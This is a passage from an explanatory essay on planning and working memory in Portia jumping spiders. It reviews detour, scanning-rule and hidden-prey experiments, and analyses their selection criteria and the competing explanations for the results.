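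Cross and colleagues call *Portia*'s behaviour almost the exact opposite of what happens at a barrier. An animal that finally goes round a barrier can seem to have had a sudden insight, but *Portia* looked over the scene before it set off, and they saw no such moment.

Differences in procedure explain part of this contrast. An animal at a wire fence can see the food the whole time and keeps being drawn to it. The spiders lost sight of the prey as soon as they came down, so they had less to resist. A barrier test also usually lets the animal fail and try again, but the 2019 trials ended at the spider's first choice. The 22 spiders that went to the front edge when there was no causeway behaved rather like a dog running up to a fence. Some might have turned round and taken the walkway if the trial had continued.

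Cross and Jackson note that significantly more spiders chose the walkway than the front edge, and they see little sign that impulse control was important. But more than a third of the spiders that chose headed straight for prey they could not reach. A fairer comparison with vertebrates would keep the prey in view and allow the spider several attempts.

### Which trials count

These experiments counted only the choices of spiders that met certain conditions, which became stricter over time. In 1997, a spider had to scan before leaving the platform and afterwards stalk a live spider, as evidence that it had been motivated to hunt. In 2019, Cross and Jackson required a spider to leave its pit within 10 minutes, spend at least 10 minutes on the tower, and direct its principal eyes at the important parts of the scene for at least 240 seconds in total. Once on the platform, it had to go directly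 to its chosen path. For example, it could not go more than 20 millimetres past the start of the walkway and then double back, or face 45 degrees or more away from its destination for over a minute.

Cross and Jackson wanted to know whether the spider had planned its route while still on the tower. A spider that wanders about on the platform can see its surroundings from there and change its mind, or it may reach the start of a path by accident. Requiring a direct approach reduced both problems and made the data simpler to analyse. The 240-second minimum fits the same purpose, since a spider that has hardly looked at the walkways cannot have planned a route along them.

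These rules are sensible for testing whether *Portia* can plan a detour, but less suitable for measuring how often it does. They select spiders that look for a long time and then go straight to a path, which is roughly how one would expect a planning spider to behave. The success rate among all the spiders that saw the prey could therefore be much lower than the 94% found among those selected.

The rule about directness could also make spiders appear to prefer the correct path when they have no preference. The 1997 experiment suggests that spiders can notice when they are on the wrong path. If some notice just before they step onto it and turn round, the rule discards trials that were about to become errors. Selecting spiders for long inspection should not have this effect, because the side with the prey is random, and a spider that guesses after a long look will still be right only half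 of the time.

This could make a result look somewhat better, but it could not plausibly account for the 2016 result. If 30 such near-errors had gone uncounted, the success rate would be 251 out of 296, or 85%, instead of 94%. The rate would fall to chance only if 236 had gone uncounted.

Discarded trials could have had even less effect on the 2019 experiment. Cross and Jackson report discarding fewer than 20% of trials, which must refer to the trials with prey, because most of the spiders that saw leaves and no causeway went to the exit wall. Each condition had 60 accepted trials, so at most 14 can have been discarded from each. If the discarded trials include those of spiders that used the exit wall, as the rules imply, all the other rules together removed at most two spiders from the condition without a causeway and five from the condition with one. Even if all five had been heading for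 the walkway, the effect of the causeway would still be large. It also appears that *P. africana* normally inspects a scene containing prey for more than four minutes, and that the 240-second rule excluded almost no spiders.

Tarsitano and Jackson's older experiment had no minimum inspection time and did not require a direct approach, yet the position of the lure still affected the spiders' choice. Most of the spiders never chose a pole, however, so this result also comes from a heavily selected group. Together, the experiments make a good case that *Portia* can choose the correct path in advance, but they do not show how often a *Portia* that sees prey across a gap will do so.

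### Tests of other jumping spiders

The spartaeines tested in 2016 all eat spiders. The most detailed comparison for other jumping spiders is Aguilar-Arguello, Gerhard and Nelson (2019), *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders*. They tested two New Zealand species, *Trite planiceps*, which lives among flax leaves, and *Marpissa marina*, which lives on fairly flat rocky shores. Like the earlier group, they worked at Canterbury, and Ximena Nelson has published with Jackson, so the study is only partly independent.

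Each spider started on a central platform with four raised platforms around it, all at the same distance and height. Two of the routes to these platforms were 25 centimetres long and two were 55. One short and one long route led to a dead house fly on a wire, and the other two led to a wire with only a disc of cork. A motor jiggled the wire while the spider faced it from the central platform. When the spider came down, it could no longer see what was on the raised platforms.

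| Species | Short, with fly | Short, no fly | Long, with fly | Long, no fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trite* | 24 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| *Marpissa* | 15 | 15 | 21 | 12 |

*Trite* strongly preferred the short routes but did not significantly prefer routes with a fly, which 31 of 53 spiders (58%) chose. *Marpissa* had no significant preference for either, and 36 of 63 (57%) chose a route with a fly. Both species chose the fly slightly more often than not, so there could be a weak effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Both percentages are far below the 94% from the two-walkway test.

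*Trite*'s preference for short routes may not involve memory, because the routes were still there when the spider reached the ground and it could have compared them then. Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues argue that the spiders made decisions on the starting platform. But the platform that a spider faced just before leaving did not reliably predict its final route in either species. The researchers contrast this with a 2006 experiment by Tarsitano, in which 19 *Portia* went to the side they had initially faced and 7 changed sides.

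*Marpissa* also scanned for longer than *Trite* (up to 32 minutes, compared with 16) but did not choose any better. This suggests that a long inspection alone does not lead a jumping spider to the correct path, which is relevant to the 240-second rule.

Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues think the task was too demanding for *Trite* and *Marpissa*, mainly because the spiders had to remember where the fly was. *Trite* had previously completed 125-centimetre detours when a moving lure remained visible. The researchers suggest that both spiders might manage routes as complex as *Portia*'s if they had experience of them, and that *Portia* is unusual in not needing that experience.

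However, the test differed from the *Portia* experiments in other ways. It had four routes instead of two, no water, and flies as prey. The spiders were wild-caught, and there was no minimum inspection time. The lack of water alone might explain some of the difference. Cross and Jackson had found that other species ignored dry walkways, and a spider with no strong reason to use the routes may not choose carefully between them.

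For *Phidippus*, the evidence is mixed. Hill's spiders reliably ran towards the strip that connected them to a fly, but Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Carducci and Jakob in which *P. audax* failed on reversed routes. *Spatial cognition in jumping spiders*, a 2016 conference abstract by Gilbert and Perkins of Cornell University, describes a choice between two paths to prey. When the paths differed in length by 15%, or 3.4 centimetres, several species of *Phidippus* showed no significant preference. As the difference grew, up to 75% or 16.7 centimetres, they became more likely to take the shorter path. When the paths were equally long, most of the spiders took the one that ended above the prey, from which they could jump down on it.

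This would be useful independent evidence that jumping spiders take account of where a path ends, not only where it starts. But the abstract does not report how many spiders were tested or whether the prey was hidden after the start. If the prey stayed visible, the spiders could have compared the paths as they went. Both paths also led to the prey, so the experiment does not test whether *Phidippus* can tell a path that leads to prey from one that does not.

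More recent work suggests that spider-eaters may not be the only jumping spiders with this ability. Cross and Jackson (2021), in *Odour priming of a mosquito-specialist predator's vision-based detouring decisions*, studied *Evarcha culicivora*, an East African jumping spider outside the Spartaeinae that specialises in mosquitoes carrying blood. They report that it chose detours according to whether the path led to more or less preferred prey, and that odour affected its motivation and attention. This conflicts with the view that jumping spiders outside the Spartaeinae can solve such tasks only with experience or with moving prey in sight. Cross and Jackson also ran the 2016 and 2019 experiments, so this is not an independent replication. Testing *Trite*, *Evarcha* and *Portia* on one apparatus, each with its preferred prey, would help separate differences between the spiders from differences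 between the tests.

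## How the spider inspects and selects a route

In the 1997 experiment, *P. fimbriata* usually chose the rod that led to the lure, but its choices could not show how it had identified that rod. Tarsitano then studied the scanning itself with Richard Andrew of the University of Sussex. They used *P. labiata*, which Tarsitano and Jackson (1994) list among the salticids that had followed short, simple detours in an earlier test. The scanning study is only partly independent of the earlier work because, although Jackson was not an author, Tarsitano was the first author of both papers.

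### A route with a gap

*Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata* (Tarsitano and Andrew, 1999) describes tests of the spiders on three kinds of detour. In one, both routes led to the lure. In the other two, a gap made one route impassable. When only one route was complete, the spiders looked at both and then chose the complete one.

In 1997, both rods were intact and only one had a lure at the end, so a spider could solve the problem by finding which rod the lure hung from. When one route has a gap, the spider also has to respond to a break somewhere between the lure and the ground.

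At first the spiders looked at both the complete and the incomplete route, but by the end of scanning they looked mostly at the complete one. Tarsitano and Andrew found that while a spider was scanning away from the lure along a horizontal part of a route, it kept turning in the same direction. When it reached the end of that part, it reversed and turned back towards the lure. After scanning, the spiders overwhelmingly headed for the route they had fixated most.

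The direction a spider's body faces is only a rough guide to what it is looking at. Each principal eye has a narrow retina that can move behind a fixed lens. Bruce, Daye and colleagues, in *Attention and distraction in the modular visual system of a jumping spider*, explain that these movements compensate for the narrow field of view. They tracked the principal eyes' gaze with an eyetracker built for salticids. Tarsitano and Jackson warn that vision researchers also use "scanning" to mean a particular pattern of retinal movement, which is different from pivoting on the spot. A spider that has stopped turning may therefore still be moving its gaze along a rampway, or across a gap to see what is on the other side. Counts of fixations based on body direction will miss these movements, so the spider may know more about a route than its turns suggest.

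### The rules worked through by hand

The two regularities and the final choice can be written as a procedure:

1. Look at the lure.
2. Turn away from the lure along a horizontal part of a route. Keep turning in the same direction for as long as that part continues.
3. Where it ends, reverse and turn back towards the lure.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several times, then head for the route with the most fixations.

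Steps 2 and 3 are Tarsitano and Andrew's scanning rules, and the choice in step 4 is the one they observed. The rest is an assumption needed to make the procedure run, because the rules do not specify which side the spider turns to next or when it stops.

Suppose the lure is straight ahead of the spider, with one rampway running from it to the left and another to the right. Each ends at a pole that goes down to the ground. Points L1 to L4 are numbered outwards from the lure along the left rampway, with L4 at the top of the pole, and R1 to R4 are numbered the same way on the right. The piece at R3 has been removed, so the right rampway, followed outwards from the lure, ends at R2.

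We also assume that the spider fixates every point it passes, both on the way out from the lure and all the way back, and then tries the other side. Fixations on the lure don't count toward either route.

| Sweep | Points fixated | Total, left | Total, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the left | L1, L2, L3, L4, L3, L2, L1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2, to the right | R1, R2, R1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3, to the left | L1, L2, L3, L4, L3, L2, L1 | 14 | 3 |
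| 4, to the right | R1, R2, R1 | 14 | 6 |

The spider correctly goes left. The gap made it turn back sooner while scanning, so it made fewer fixations on the side with the gap. It did not need to recognise the gap as a gap or compare two complete paths.

If both routes are intact, four sweeps give each route 14 fixations, and the spider has no reason to prefer either. After three sweeps, the side it looked at first leads 14 to 7, so it takes that route. Under this procedure, a group of spiders facing two similar, complete routes should have no shared preference, but each spider should still tend to take the route it happened to look at more.

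A stretch with $n$ points gets $2n-1$ fixations on each sweep, so the position of the gap should matter. If R4 is missing instead of R3, the broken route gets five fixations per sweep, and after four sweeps the complete route has 14 fixations and the broken one has 10. A spider that began on the right and stopped after three sweeps would have fixated the broken route 10 times and the complete one only 7 times, and would choose wrongly. If spiders use this procedure, mistakes should therefore be most common when the gap is far from the lure and the spider has not looked for long.

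A spider that followed the procedure exactly would also usually take the longer of two complete routes. If one route has six points and the other four, the longer one gets 11 fixations per sweep and the shorter one 7. *Risk assessment and the use of novel shortcuts in spatial detouring tasks* reports that *P. fimbriata* was more likely to choose the easiest and shortest routes when escaping from a stressful situation. An escaping spider has no lure to scan from, so it may choose differently, and the result does not refute the procedure for hunting. But it does suggest that *Portia* can also compare paths without counting fixations.

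### Two explanations for the shift in scanning

One of Tarsitano and Andrew's main observations was that the real spiders began by looking at both routes and ended by looking mostly at one. The table does not reproduce this change, because 7 of the 10 fixations in each pair of sweeps fall on the complete route, however long the spider looks.

An obvious explanation is that the spider found the gap, rejected that route and stopped looking at it. It would then have to remember, while still scanning, that it had ruled that route out.

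However, the rules could produce a shift without any such memory. A spider that turns back towards the lure may meet something else on the route and start turning outwards again before it gets there. This is more likely on the complete route, where it has farther to go before it reaches the lure and can cross to the other side.

Suppose that after each sweep the spider has a one in five chance of crossing over if it is on the complete route, and a one in two chance if it is on the broken one. If half the spiders start on each side, 50% are on the complete route during the first sweep, 65% during the second and about 70% during the third. The figure levels off at 71%. Each spider is following the same rule throughout and has not rejected anything, yet the group moves towards the complete route because it is harder to leave. (The crossing probabilities are invented, and other values would give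 a larger or smaller shift.)

Tarsitano and Andrew say that the rules channelled the scanning onto the complete route, which fits this second explanation well. The two explanations predict different behaviour late in the inspection. If the spider is only following the rules and looks at the broken route again, it should scan it much as it did the first time, whereas a spider that has rejected the route should look away sooner or not return to it at all.

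### From looking to leaving

The last step differs from the scanning rules because it depends on the whole scan. A spider can scan along a rampway and turn back at its end by responding only to what is in front of it. To choose the route it has fixated most, it needs something that builds up over the scan. This could be much cruder than a count. For example, each look at a route might slightly strengthen the spider's tendency to go there.

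Alternatively, the spider may keep no running total and simply set off towards whatever it is looking at when it decides to leave. If it spends most of its time facing the complete route, it will probably be facing that route then, so it will usually take the route it has fixated most. In the worked example, 14 of the 20 fixations were to the left, so a spider that set off after a randomly chosen fixation would go left 70% of the time, whereas one that compared the totals would always go left. Tarsitano and Andrew found that spiders overwhelmingly chose the most-fixated route, which favours the comparison. But the spiders were looking mostly at the complete route by the end, so following the last look would also lead them to the most-fixated route more than 70% of the time, and the two possibilities are hard to separate.

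A spider may also keep looking at a route because it has already chosen that route. Since the spiders controlled their own gaze, the link between fixations and choice does not show that fixations caused the choice.

A good test would be to attach a long horizontal strip to the broken route, on the lure's side of the gap, so that the spider had more to scan but still no way across. The strip should draw spiders to the broken route if accumulated fixations determine the choice, but make little difference if the spiders are looking for a connection between the lure and the ground. The test would also help show whether looking causes choosing, because the experimenter would control how much there was to look at.

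Tarsitano and Jackson thought *P. fimbriata* needed confidence before it would attempt a detour, and that confidence could also come from the difference between the two routes' totals. If neither route was far enough ahead, the spider might leave the platform without a destination. This is consistent with the behavior of the spiders that chose neither pole in 1997, 85% of which wandered around the base before walking off, although spiders that had lost interest in the lure would probably do the same.

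With one addition, the rules would also work for the 1997 apparatus. They are about horizontal parts, and those routes also had vertical poles, but a vertical pole lies in a single compass direction, so a spider can follow it up or down without turning to the side. The spider would need a further rule for moving its gaze from the pole to the next rampway. With that rule, scanning outwards from the lure would take its gaze along the correct rod and never along the other one, which was attached to an empty dish. The rules would also work for reversed routes, because a spider that keeps turning as long as the rampway continues can end up facing directly away from the lure. It would never do so if it looked only at things that lay closer to the prey.

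### Changing course on the way

Scanning covers only the part of the detour before the spider sets off. Tarsitano studied the walk itself, called the locomotory phase, in *Route selection by a jumping spider (Portia labiata) during the locomotory phase of a detour* (2006). As the spider walks, it sees the poles and rampways from new positions and could choose its route again.

Nineteen spiders went to the side they had first faced, and seven, more than a quarter, changed sides. If the first direction had no bearing on the final one, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. So the direction a *P. labiata* first faces predicts where it will go, though not perfectly.

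Some of the 73% of spiders that ended up on the side they first faced may have left without choosing a route, since an undecided spider would end up on that side about half the time. On that assumption, the 7 spiders (27%) that changed sides imply another 7 that were equally undecided and stayed by chance, which leaves 12 of the 26 with a firm initial choice. The true number could be higher, since a spider may first face one way and then settle on the other before it starts walking. It could be lower if some spiders with no initial preference tended to keep going in the same direction out of habit.

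A spider that changed sides may have seen from the ground that its first choice was wrong, or it may have forgotten where it was going. These explanations have opposite implications for how well the spider planned, and the split of 19 to 7 does not distinguish between them.

The spiders that gave up at the top of the wrong pole in 1997 are better evidence that spiders make some decisions while walking. Hill had treated each turn *Phidippus* made towards the missing fly as the start of a new segment of the pursuit. In his account, the spider could correct its course without having planned the whole route.

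Scanning therefore seems to determine, at least in many cases, where the spider goes first. In the laboratory, this first choice matters most because a bent rod has no branches. A bush has junctions all the way along, where a spider could stop and scan again. The two-route experiments test whether the spider looks ahead at all, but not how far ahead it looks in a bush.

### Barrett's argument from simple rules

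The scanning rules matter to the debate about planning because either side can cite them. Louise Barrett, a psychologist who studies how animals' bodies and surroundings shape their behaviour, argues in *Beyond the Brain* (2011) that simple rules of looking and moving can produce *Portia*'s detours, so we need not assume that the spider plans them internally.

Her wider target is the habit of explaining complicated behaviour by something equally complicated in the head. An observer sees a spider inspect a scene, turn its back on its prey and arrive by a long, indirect path, and concludes that it must have pictured the path beforehand. But the observer sees the whole layout at once, and the spider does not. It has a very narrow field of sharp vision, and a rule that keeps its gaze moving along horizontal edges. In a layout where one edge runs unbroken from the prey and another is cut short,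 these two facts are enough to make it look longer at the unbroken one. If it then goes where it has looked most, it will reach the prey. The rampways themselves hold the information about how the route fits together, and the spider doesn't have to copy it into its brain. (Some philosophers go further and count such parts of the surroundings as parts of the thinking, a view called extended cognition.)

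The worked example supports much of this. The procedure picks the complete route without anything that corresponds to a map, and none of its steps refers to gaps. It also explains why the spiders turn back at the ends of horizontal parts, which a full mental picture would not lead one to expect. Barrett's explanation is simpler than one in which the spider builds a model of the apparatus and mentally walks along it, and nothing in Tarsitano and Andrew's results requires the more elaborate process.

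Work on ants suggests the same. Desert ants also stop, turn on the spot and pause to look in different directions. *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits* compares a model of the ant's brain circuits with high-speed videos of the Australian ant *Melophorus bagoti*. The researchers measured how long each pause lasted, how far each turn went and when the turning reversed. They did not adjust the model to match these measurements, because they wanted to know whether scanning would arise from the circuit on its own. An animal can thus have regular patterns of looking that a person would describe as rules, although its brain stores no list of rules. The comparison with the videos was only qualitative, and findings in ants may not apply to spiders. The model's scans are also measured relative to a goal direction, so even here the simple mechanism works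 together with information about where the animal is heading.

### What the rules leave out

In 1997, Tarsitano and Jackson found no simple rule linking the type of route to the spiders' behaviour. This is evidence against rules such as "take forward routes only", but it is a weak reply to Barrett, because the scanning rules concern how the spider directs its gaze rather than types of route.

The spider must retain the result of its scan after it loses the view that produced it. The scanning rules describe how the spider moves its gaze while it can see the lure. In the 1997 experiment, once the spider had left the platform, it could still see both poles but not that one of them was connected to prey. Scanning again from the ground would not have helped, because the scan begins at the lure.

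Some internal state must therefore have preserved the result of the spider's inspection between the platform and the pole. That state is a representation in the sense defined earlier. It could be as slight as a tendency to approach one pole or one side of the base, which Barrett could accept without accepting that the spider has a map. But simple rules and the visible surroundings then do not fully explain the choice of route, because the spider must also retain the result of its inspection.

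The scanning procedure also contains nothing that would explain why so many spiders in 1997 turned back at the top of the wrong pole.

### Whether following rules can be planning

Barrett's conclusion depends on treating rules and planning as alternatives, but every planning program in artificial intelligence consists of rules, including the ones that solve Geffner's formal problem. A chess program follows fixed instructions when it compares the positions that different moves would produce, and it is still looking ahead. A system that follows rules is planning if those rules select an action because of where it leads.

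The scanning procedure roughly meets the definition of planning given at the start. The spider selects a route, or at least a first destination, before it starts walking. An unbroken connection to the lure produces more fixations than a broken one, so the number of fixations gives some information about where the routes lead. Changing the far end of a route, by moving the lure or cutting a rampway, changes which pole the spider approaches at the near end. For this one choice only, the procedure approximates part of what Geffner's transition function $f$ does, which is to give the result of each action.

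This is a very modest kind of planning. Cross and Jackson (2016) similarly limit their use of the word, explaining that they are not concerned with spiders planning for a future time. The procedure would not let a spider predict how long a walk will take or decide what to do if a rampway collapses. A spider using it would also have trouble with a layout where the longest unbroken edge was not part of the route to the prey.

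Scanning does not clearly show that *Portia* is what Dennett calls a Popperian creature, one that tests possible actions internally before it acts. A scanning spider instead examines the real rampways with its eyes, which is safer and easier than walking along them and so brings much the same benefit as an internal test. To show that *Portia* does more than this, an experiment would have to make it work out something about a route that it could not see, such as the effect of joining two paths that it had seen only separately.

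The decoy experiment would affect this judgement too. If a useless strip of rampway attracted spiders as strongly as a real connection, their choices would depend on how much edge there was to follow, and complete routes happen to have more edge in most layouts. The spiders would still be choosing in advance, but saying that they used information about where the routes led would overstate the result. If they ignored the strip, the case for planning would be considerably stronger than it is on the existing experiments.

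## Tests that change the prey while it is hidden

A spider that chooses the right walkway has remembered something about where to go, but not necessarily anything about the prey itself, such as what kind of spider it was or how many there were. Researchers at Canterbury tested for memory of the prey by hiding it, changing it while it was out of sight and then showing it again.

### Leaping instead of looking

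Psychologists use this method, called expectancy violation, with infants and other subjects that cannot say what they remember. The infant sees a scene, a screen hides it, and the experimenter either changes the scene or leaves it alone. If infants look longer at a changed scene, they have probably compared it with a memory of the earlier one. But the new scene might be more interesting, so the experimenter also needs a group of infants who see that scene both before and after the screen.

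The Canterbury researchers measured two things that *P. africana* does readily: leaping at a spider a few body lengths away and finishing a detour to prey. Looking time would be an awkward measure for *Portia*. Cross and colleagues describe its visual inspection as slow and methodical, so a spider may stare at a scene for minutes whether or not anything has changed.

In these tests, fewer attacks are taken as a sign of surprise, unlike in infant studies, where the sign is longer looking. Spiders can also attack less for many other reasons, such as fright, distraction or an unappetising lure, so the experiments depend heavily on their controls.

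The word "expectancy" also suggests a more demanding ability than the spider tests require. Gatto, Loukola and Agrillo (2021) explain in *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* that in many of the experiments on infants and monkeys, the subject watches items join or leave a hidden group and has to work out what should now be there. The spiders saw nothing added or taken away, so they only had to remember what they had seen.

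### A different prey behind the shutter

In *Specialised use of working memory by Portia africana, a spider-eating salticid*, Cross and Jackson (2013) tested adult females that had not eaten for a week. Each spider walked up a ramp towards a window, where a lure hung 50 millimetres beyond the ramp's end. The lure jerked forward and back every 15 seconds, because motionless lures had drawn fewer responses in preliminary trials.

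After the spider had faced the lure for 30 seconds, the experimenters pulled the lure back and lowered a shutter for 90 seconds. In control trials they took the lure off its pin and put the same one back, and in the other trials they replaced it with a different lure. They then raised the shutter and gave the spider five minutes to leap. Walls and a ceiling hid the experimenters' movements from the spider throughout.

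The lures came from four species that *P. africana* encounters in the wild, although the laboratory-reared test spiders had never met any of them. Two were species of *Argyrodes*, small spiders that steal insects from other spiders' webs. The others were *Pycnacantha tribulis* and *Arachnura scorpionoides*, which build their own webs. *Arachnura* has a brown and a yellow form, so the experimenters could change the colour without changing the species.

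In all six comparisons, significantly fewer spiders leapt when the lure had changed than when it had stayed the same.

| First lure | Changed lure | $\chi^2$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Argyrodes* species 1 | *Argyrodes* species 2 | 17.88 | < 0.001 |
| *Argyrodes* species 2 | *Argyrodes* species 1 | 7.93 | 0.005 |
| *Pycnacantha* | Brown *Arachnura* | 23.03 | < 0.001 |
| Brown *Arachnura* | *Pycnacantha* | 32.20 | < 0.001 |
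| Brown *Arachnura* | Yellow *Arachnura* | 7.62 | 0.006 |
| Yellow *Arachnura* | Brown *Arachnura* | 6.13 | 0.013 |

Each group contained 35 or 50 spiders. For groups of this size, the largest value in the table corresponds to a drop of roughly 50 to 70 percentage points in the share of spiders leaping, and the smallest to a drop of roughly 10 to 30 points. Changing the lure's colour while keeping its species and size the same therefore had a clearly weaker effect than changing it from brown *Arachnura* to *Pycnacantha*.

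It is less clear which features the spiders were comparing. The *Pycnacantha* lures were 5 millimetres long and the *Arachnura* lures paired with them were 8 millimetres, so size alone might explain the strongest result. The two *Argyrodes* species were equally long but differed in outline and surface area. Cross and Jackson acknowledge that the brown and yellow lures may have differed in brightness as well as hue. The spiders remembered enough about the prey's appearance to tell these pairs apart, but they may not have classified the lures by species.

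### Why a hungry spider might not leap

A dislike of particular lures does not seem to explain these results. If it did, the spiders should also have attacked those lures less often in the control trials, where the lure stayed the same, but Cross and Jackson found no significant difference between the control groups within each pair (the smallest $P$ value was 0.584). They also made every change in both directions. A spider that saw *Pycnacantha* after the shutter rose was more likely to leap if the first lure had also been *Pycnacantha*, so something about the first lure must have lasted through the 90 seconds.

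It is still unclear why a Portia that has fasted for a week would refuse a spider that is suitable prey. Cross and Jackson suggest that the bare ramp was a dangerous place to stay while working out what the new prey was. They predict that spiders with somewhere to hide would hesitate and then attack. In this experiment, spiders that leapt at a changed lure took no longer to do so than spiders in the control trials. But delays were measured only for spiders that leapt, and the most hesitant ones may have left without leaping.

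A more general explanation is that any noticeable change makes *Portia* cautious. The experiment partly tested this with trials in which the lure came back as a different dead animal of the same kind, turned 90 or 180 degrees from the first. The number of attacks did not fall significantly, so the effect of changing the kind of prey was not just a reaction to a new image or to some trace of the swap, such as a slightly different mounting.

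This does not entirely rule out caution, since the spiders may not have noticed that the prey had turned. But even if caution explains why a spider does not leap at a different kind of prey, the spider must have remembered the first kind to notice the change.

The shutter result could also be explained by priming, without the spider having expected anything. In priming, seeing one kind of prey would make the spider readier to attack that kind for a few minutes. Cross and Jackson cite earlier experiments in which the smell of a prey species made *P. fimbriata* and *Evarcha culicivora* more attentive to the sight of that prey, even though the spiders had never seen it before. If priming explains the shutter result, it increased attacks on the familiar lure without reducing attacks on the changed one.

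Testing a third group of spiders, which saw an empty window before the shutter came down, could show which explanation is right, provided that enough of them stayed on the ramp. If they leapt as often as the controls, the change must have deterred the spiders whose lure was changed. If they leapt as rarely as the spiders with a changed lure, seeing the same prey twice must have encouraged the controls. In both cases the spider must remember the kind of prey while it is hidden, but only the first involves anything like surprise.

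*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* uses *Portia*'s hunting to argue that, when deciding how far to favour a simpler explanation, researchers should choose a null hypothesis based on what they already know about an animal's brain and way of life. By this standard, *Portia*'s good eyesight and varied, dangerous prey are reasons to take complex explanations seriously. These traits are not much help in choosing between priming and surprise, because a hunter of dangerous prey could benefit from either.

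Cross and Jackson also propose that the memory is partly innate, with a short look at a common prey species activating a representation that the spider was born with. They think this is more realistic than the spider learning the prey's features, because it saw the lure for only 30 seconds from the end of the ramp and for at most three minutes on the way up. But in the route experiments, *Portia* learned the layout of an unfamiliar apparatus from one inspection, so it seems able to learn what one lure looks like in a few minutes. Repeating the test with prey spiders from another continent would help distinguish the two explanations, because *P. africana* is less likely to have innate representations of them.

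### The same prey turned round

The orientation trials consisted of eight comparisons, six with an *Argyrodes* species and two with yellow *Arachnura*. Seven had a $P$ value of 0.10 or higher. The eighth, in which *Argyrodes* changed from facing right to facing left, had a $P$ value of 0.040.

Cross and Jackson used a stricter threshold of 0.017 where the same data entered several tests, and they count this result as non-significant. It is unclear whether the stricter threshold applies, because this control group appears in only one of the comparisons they list. Even so, one borderline result is weak evidence that orientation has an effect. If it had none, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one of eight tests would fall below 0.05, and the opposite change, from left to right, gave a $P$ value of 0.407.

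The other seven comparisons are not strong evidence against an effect either. Most groups in these trials had 35 spiders. If about half the spiders leap, two groups of that size must differ by at least nine spiders, or 26 percentage points, for the difference to be significant. A drop as large as the one caused by a change of colour could therefore have failed to reach significance in any single comparison.

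Even if changing the prey's orientation truly had no effect on whether the spiders leapt, they might still have remembered which way the prey had been facing. Cross and Jackson predicted this result, pointing out that prey often turn round while out of sight. A new orientation therefore gives *Portia* little reason to think it has found a different animal. Testing whether the spider remembers the orientation would require a task in which the right response depends on it.

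The result counts against the idea that the spider stores something like a photograph and lays it over the new scene, because a turned lure would not match. A spider could still rotate the stored picture until it fits, as people seem to do when they compare two drawings of an object. Cross and Jackson doubt this, partly because a turned lure did not slow the spiders down. But the delay before leaping did not differ measurably even when the lure's species changed, which the spiders clearly detected. They also had up to five minutes to leap, so a few extra seconds of mental rotation could easily have gone unnoticed.

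### One, two and many

In the second experiment, reported in *Representation of different exact numbers of prey by a spider-eating predator*, Cross and Jackson (2017) changed the number of prey. They used young *P. africana*, 5 millimetres long. Each spider saw between one and six prey from a starting tower, then climbed down, followed a walkway and climbed a second tower, whose opaque walls hid the prey. During this climb, the experimenters either put back the same scene or replaced it with one containing a different number of prey. At the top, the spider could see the prey again and either cross a ramp to reach them or leave by another path.

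Fewer spiders crossed the ramp after most of the changes in prey number that Cross and Jackson tried than when the number stayed the same.

| Numbers seen before and after, in either order | Difference | Ratio | Did fewer spiders cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
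| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1.33 | No detectable effect |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 2 | No detectable effect |

Cross and Jackson conclude that *P. africana* treats one and two as separate numbers and three or more as "many". Their paper reports significant differences "in most instances" of the first six changes. They made a slightly stronger claim in an interview with Ruth Milne, who quotes them in *Can spiders really count?* (2017) as finding consistent evidence for every change except those between three and four and between three and six.

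Neither the difference nor the ratio between the numbers of prey explains this pattern. Going from two prey to three had a detectable effect, but going from three to six did not, even though it added three animals instead of one and doubled the total. Many vertebrates seem to estimate numbers in a way that depends on the ratio between them. Gatto and colleagues call this the approximate number system and contrast it with an object-tracking system, which holds up to three or four objects separately in working memory.

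The spiders' results look more like object tracking. If the spider remembers the exact number of prey up to three, and remembers any larger number as three, it should respond to the first six changes in the table and ignore the last two. As with orientation, though, a lack of effect does not show that the spider cannot tell the scenes apart. It may notice that three prey have become six but not respond, because three were already more than it could eat.

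### Amount, danger and general caution

Changing the number of prey also changes other features of the scene, such as how much of the view the prey fill and how far apart they are. Cross and Jackson therefore also ran trials that kept the number the same but changed the size or arrangement of the prey, and they found no significant effect. These trials make it unlikely that the spiders were responding only to the total area of the prey or the shape of the group. A complementary test would change the number while keeping the total area constant, so that a spider tracking only area would detect no change.

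A *Portia* that finds two spiders where it saw one might hold back because the hunt has become more dangerous. If it finds one where it saw two, it might leave because there is less to eat. The effect was the same whether the number rose or fell, so neither reason could explain all the results alone, but together they could. This would be a different explanation of why the spiders gave up, but they would still have to know that the number had risen or fallen.

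The number experiment is also a better test of general caution than the shutter experiment. If anything new in a scene made *P. africana* wary, the change from three prey to six should have stopped more spiders than the change from one to two, because three extra prey are a conspicuous change. Caution could still explain the results if the spider registers changes among small numbers but not among larger ones, which is very close to what Cross and Jackson concluded about its memory.

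The number of companions also seems to matter to *P. africana* in other settings. Gatto and colleagues describe a study by Nelson and Jackson in which these spiders settled near a prey nest more readily when one other *P. africana* was already there than when there were none, two or three. This makes it more plausible that the spiders attend to small numbers in nature, but a spider choosing where to settle can see its companions and does not have to remember them.

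### How the spider might keep count

Cross and colleagues propose that *Portia* picks out the prey slowly, one at a time, and keeps a separate representation of each in working memory. They do not think it recognizes the number at a glance, as people do with two or three objects (subitizing), because primates respond within seconds while *Portia* usually takes a minute or more.

The slow response is only indirect evidence, since a spider might register the number quickly and act on it much later. A better reason for their view is that the principal eyes see very little at once, so the spider may have to look at the prey one at a time. Its memory could then record what it found as it looked, such as a second animal and then no more. It seems less likely to record the exact movements it made while looking, because rearranging the prey would have changed those movements but had no detectable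 effect.

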